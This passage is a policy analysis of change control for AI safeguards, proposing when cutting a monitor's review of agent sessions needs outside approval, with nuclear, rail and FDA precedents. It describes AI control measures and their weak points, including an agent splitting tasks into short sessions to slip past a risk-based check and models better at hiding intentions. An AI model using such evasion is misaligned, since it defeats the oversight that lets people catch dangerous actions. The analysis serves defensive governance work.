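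People who prefer risk estimates would want to know how often agents do something dangerous. Suppose the developer runs 10 million tool-using sessions a year, and one in 100 million would cause serious harm unless the monitor stopped it. The monitor would miss one about every 100 years if it read every session, and about every 13 years if it read a quarter of them. If the true rate is one in 10 billion, those intervals would be about 10,000 years and 1,300 years. A year in which the monitor caught nothing would be compatible with either rate.

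The developer would also need a threshold, and AI has no agreed equivalent of the limits on core damage. As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues treat a yearly chance of one in 10 million or higher of an event that kills at least 1,000 people as unacceptable. At the higher rate of dangerous sessions, the developer could meet that standard only if each missed session's chance of killing at least 1,000 people were below about one in 775,000. No data could currently establish this, so the developer would have to find better evidence or let someone outside decide.

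A regulator that cared about effectiveness would have the developer test the monitor. The developer could plant 100 dangerous sessions among the ordinary ones and count how many the monitor stopped. On the figures above, the count would fall from about 90 to about 22, so the developer would need approval.

But the developer might find a better way to save money, such as running a quick check on every session and having the monitor read only the quarter that looked riskiest. OpenAI uses a similar two-stage design, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events. If the monitor still stopped about 90 of the 100 planted sessions,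 the developer could make this change without approval. That result would be reliable only if the planted sessions resembled what a real agent would do, and they might not.

If the depth of review depends on the stakes, reviewers would mainly ask what could happen if the developer's reasoning were wrong. The developer couldn't use its agents' good behavior as a reason to call the change minor. The worked safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) uses a cautious assumption from earlier research, that the model is misaligned. British nuclear inspectors similarly expect a licensee to assume that no safety system would intervene. Independent specialists and an outside body should examine the proposal if the agents can reach the internet and the company's code, but a colleague's check might be enough if they only sort files in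 a closed sandbox.

The table compares the two ways of saving money:

| What matters | A random quarter | The riskiest quarter | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any visible reduction | Outside approval | Outside approval | The number of sessions the monitor reads |
| Written limits | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording | The developer's commitments |
| Estimated risk | Outside approval, unless the developer can show the increase is small | The same, though the increase may be smaller | The rate of dangerous sessions and the harm they would do |
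| Effectiveness | Outside approval | The developer decides, if the monitor does as well as before | Tests with planted sessions |
| The stakes | Outside approval if the agents could do serious harm | The same | What the agents can reach and damage |

The views differ most on the riskiest quarter. Sending it to a reviewer could delay a change that reduces safety only slightly, but leaving it to the developer means trusting a test that the developer designed and wants to pass. A sensible compromise would be to let an outsider choose the planted sessions.

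Checking only the riskiest sessions also makes it hard to estimate how many the monitor would have flagged in total. If it flags five sessions in a random quarter, it would probably have flagged about 20 overall. Five flags in the riskiest quarter don't support such an estimate, because nobody knows how the other sessions compare. The developer could focus on the riskiest sessions and still estimate the total by also checking a small random sample of the sessions that looked safe.

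### Assembling a trigger

AI is often compared to nuclear power. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that David Robinson, who used to lead the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, wants AI companies to adopt "layers of redundancy" like those at nuclear plants. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing models that developers use internally, cites American reactor licensing rules.

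Little work seems to apply nuclear or aviation change control directly to AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the use of established risk management methods in frontier AI as "comparatively limited". It names two proposals that adapt nuclear and aviation practice, but these cover identifying, analysing and managing risk in general. The paper leaves out monitoring, review and record-keeping, where change control would mostly belong, to keep its scope manageable.

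A trigger for AI safeguards therefore has to combine elements from other fields. It would start with a list of the safeguards the developer relies on, like the list of controls in a nuclear safety basis. Each entry should be as specific as a commitment to keep two pumps in separate rooms. For example, the developer would write "The monitor reads every tool-using session and can pause the agent" instead of "we monitor our agents."

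*Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to AI developers' safety frameworks, quotes a threshold that originally applied to a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially. The later version applies only to a model that "has been used" in this way, so the developer no longer has to act just because a model has the ability.

Next, the developer needs a baseline. The NRC requires reactor operators to compare a new emergency plan with the last one the agency approved. An AI developer should also compare each change with the original arrangement. Otherwise, a later cut in monitoring from a quarter of sessions to a fifth would look small, even though the monitor originally read every session.

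The direction-only test comes from the Department of Energy's 2010 guide. The developer would ask whether a change makes a safeguard cover less, act more slowly or depend more on another safeguard. If so, the change would go to a reviewer. Doubtful cases would follow the NRC's emergency planning rule, under which an operator needs approval unless it can show that its plan would be no less effective.

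The idea of reviewing changes more heavily when they are hard to monitor or reverse comes from the European railway rule. A developer can restore a narrowed filter within hours, but it cannot recall published weights. It could reverse a cut to session reviews the next day by having the monitor read everything again, but it could not undo what an agent did in an unread session, and might never learn about it. The cut also removes some of the evidence that would show it was a mistake, which is a good reason to review it more heavily.

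Answering the railway rule's question about earlier changes requires a log of past reductions. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, draw a similar lesson from nuclear power and recommend recording decisions that trade off risks and the reasons for them. They cite research that found the way Japan's nuclear industry was governed before the Fukushima accident encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge".

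A log would help even when a developer announces its changes. Anthropic used to tie its comprehensive assessments partly to a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of the resources behind a model. It replaced this with Risk Reports every three to six months. According to *Silent Revision*, the company announced the new schedule but not that it had dropped the old trigger. An entry under "when we reassess our models" would have shown both changes.

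The log should also be hard to alter. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends keeping agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite. A developer could keep its log of reductions the same way.

Finally, someone outside the product team has to review the change. Britain's nuclear licensees use independent assessors, and so do European railways for significant changes. Naming the reviewer in advance would stop a team from looking for someone likely to agree. OpenAI's September guidelines offer a partial model. They would let several senior managers each veto a training run, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would ideally add the board and technical staff, so that the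 vetoes are not concentrated at one level of management. All the managers work for a company that benefits from the run, so someone outside the company should also review the most serious reductions.

### No approved safety basis

The most basic objection is that a nuclear operator compares a change with something its regulator has approved, whereas no regulator has approved an AI developer's safeguards. The developer would have to write its own baseline and could make it vague enough to permit almost anything.

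A safety case could partly fill this gap. Buhl and colleagues propose that developers write one for each system, which an independent third party would typically review. Their sketch allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model, after which the developer must prepare a new case. A developer could set a similar condition for its safeguards, such as requiring a new case if the monitor no longer reads every session.

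OpenAI's September guidelines come close to this, but The Indian Express notes that they cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. They would therefore not apply if the company reduced its monitoring of working agents. The company's later account of its safety process covers deployment but does not say that reducing a safeguard would by itself require a new case.

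Critics doubt that such documents are enough to show a system is safe. thezvi considered OpenAI's guidelines a good list to aim for, but did not think that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wanted attempted misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it. This would be useful here, because blocked attempts are some of the best evidence of how much a developer needs its monitor.

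Another critic, Greenblatt, argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues report this criticism and reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development and stays in use until the system is retired. If nobody updated the case after release, it would be little help when the developer cut its monitoring six months later.

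They also object to turning safety case arguments into fixed standards, because safety cases are supposed to leave engineers free to find the best way to make a particular system safe. The trigger uses a list of specific commitments but doesn't make them fixed standards. Breaking a commitment only sends the change to a reviewer, and the developer can still argue that the new arrangement is safe enough.

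The objection remains partly valid. A baseline approved only by the developer is weaker than one approved by a regulator, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Still, outsiders can compare a published baseline with later practice, and they can criticise a vague one as soon as it appears.

### Fast models and adaptable adversaries

Nuclear plants run for decades, but AI developers replace their models within months or even weeks. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, the month after GPT-6 Astra. If each review took three months, a developer might replace the model before the reviewer finished.

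One answer is to review changes to safeguards rather than every change to a model. The developer can also get approval for some changes in advance, as makers of medical software can in the United States. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes the Food and Drug Administration's "predetermined change control plan". This is perhaps the closest thing AI has to nuclear change control. The maker specifies which changes it expects to make and how it will keep the software safe and effective while making them. It then monitors how the software performs in use.

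For example, an AI developer could agree in advance that it may change how it selects sessions for the monitor as long as the monitor still stops at least 85 of 100 planted sessions. This would work less well than in medicine, because software that reads scans has a narrow task and its mistakes are easier to define.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) draws on safety engineering to argue that continuous risk management suits changing systems better than one-off certification. A new model can weaken a safeguard even if nobody has changed the safeguard itself. For example, if the new model is better at hiding its intentions, a monitor reading the same share of sessions will catch less. The developer should therefore repeat the test with planted sessions for every new model. InfoCom reports that OpenAI has proposed that the criteria for crossing the first common capability limit should focus on whether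 people can monitor a model.

Unlike a fire, an adversary can learn how a safeguard works and adapt to it. An attacker who learned that the quick check ignored short sessions could split a long task into many short ones, and a capable agent might do the same. Random selection is harder to evade, which is another reason to keep a random sample.

A developer that learned of a reliable way around its monitor could follow the Department of Energy's steps for newly discovered weaknesses. It would first make the system safe, then evaluate the weakness as if the developer had proposed introducing it. To find such weaknesses sooner, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape its training environments and reach the internet.

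Publishing every weakness would help attackers, so the outside reviewer should see the full log and the public should see only a summary. The drawback is that the public would find it harder to check the reviewer.

### Estimates without accidents

Engineers have long records of how often pumps and valves fail, but AI developers have few serious accidents to count, and a record from last year's models may not apply to this year's. This lack of data is a strong objection to relying on risk estimates alone, but a direction-only trigger needs no accident data. The reviewer still needs some evidence to decide whether to approve the change, and researchers have begun to develop numerical methods that could help.

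*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model combines the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage they do. In seven of the nine models, the estimated risk was higher with the AI systems available at the time than without AI.

The inputs were mostly judgements. Nine cybersecurity experts gave two rounds of estimates for one of the models and discussed their disagreements in between. The researchers also had language models act as experts. The two groups estimated similar probabilities but differed more on quantities such as the number of attackers, and the language models often predicted a smaller increase from AI. The human experts' estimates also varied much more for quantities than for probabilities.

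Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They published them so that experts could see exactly where they disagree.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods, which combine expert judgement with limited data. Suppose experts think it equally likely that a monitor catches 90 per cent of dangerous sessions or only 60 per cent. The developer plants ten, and the monitor catches seven. That result has about a 5.7 per cent chance if the monitor is good and a 21.5 per cent chance if it is poor. The probability that the monitor is poor therefore rises from 50 per cent to:

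21.5 / (21.5 + 5.7) ≈ 79 per cent

Ten tests are enough to change a reasonable person's mind about the monitor, but they are much weaker evidence about the chance of a catastrophe, which also depends on how often agents do dangerous things and whether anything else would stop them.

### Replacing a poor safeguard

Mandatory review could also make AI less safe by discouraging improvements. Suppose the current monitor reads every session but catches only 60 per cent of the dangerous ones, while a new system would read half the sessions and catch 85 per cent of all the dangerous ones. A direction-only test might still send the new system to review because it reads fewer sessions, and a busy team might keep the old monitor to avoid the paperwork.

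The developer can avoid much of this problem by adding the new system before removing the old one. Adding a safeguard would need no approval as long as it did not weaken another, and running both would produce evidence for the reviewer. But two monitors cost more than one, so the reviewer should have a short deadline. The NRC's quality assurance rule provides a precedent with its 60-day limit, but 60 days would be too long for AI, and treating a missed deadline as approval would be risky when a mistake could do great harm. The decision could instead pass to someone more senior if the reviewer missed the deadline.

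Developers might also hesitate to adopt new safeguards if they would later have to justify removing them. A trial period of, say, three months would help. During the trial, a developer could drop the safeguard without review, provided that it had not relied on the safeguard to justify releasing a model or giving agents more access. After that, the developer would have to add the safeguard to its list or stop using it, because otherwise it could avoid review by calling every safeguard a trial.
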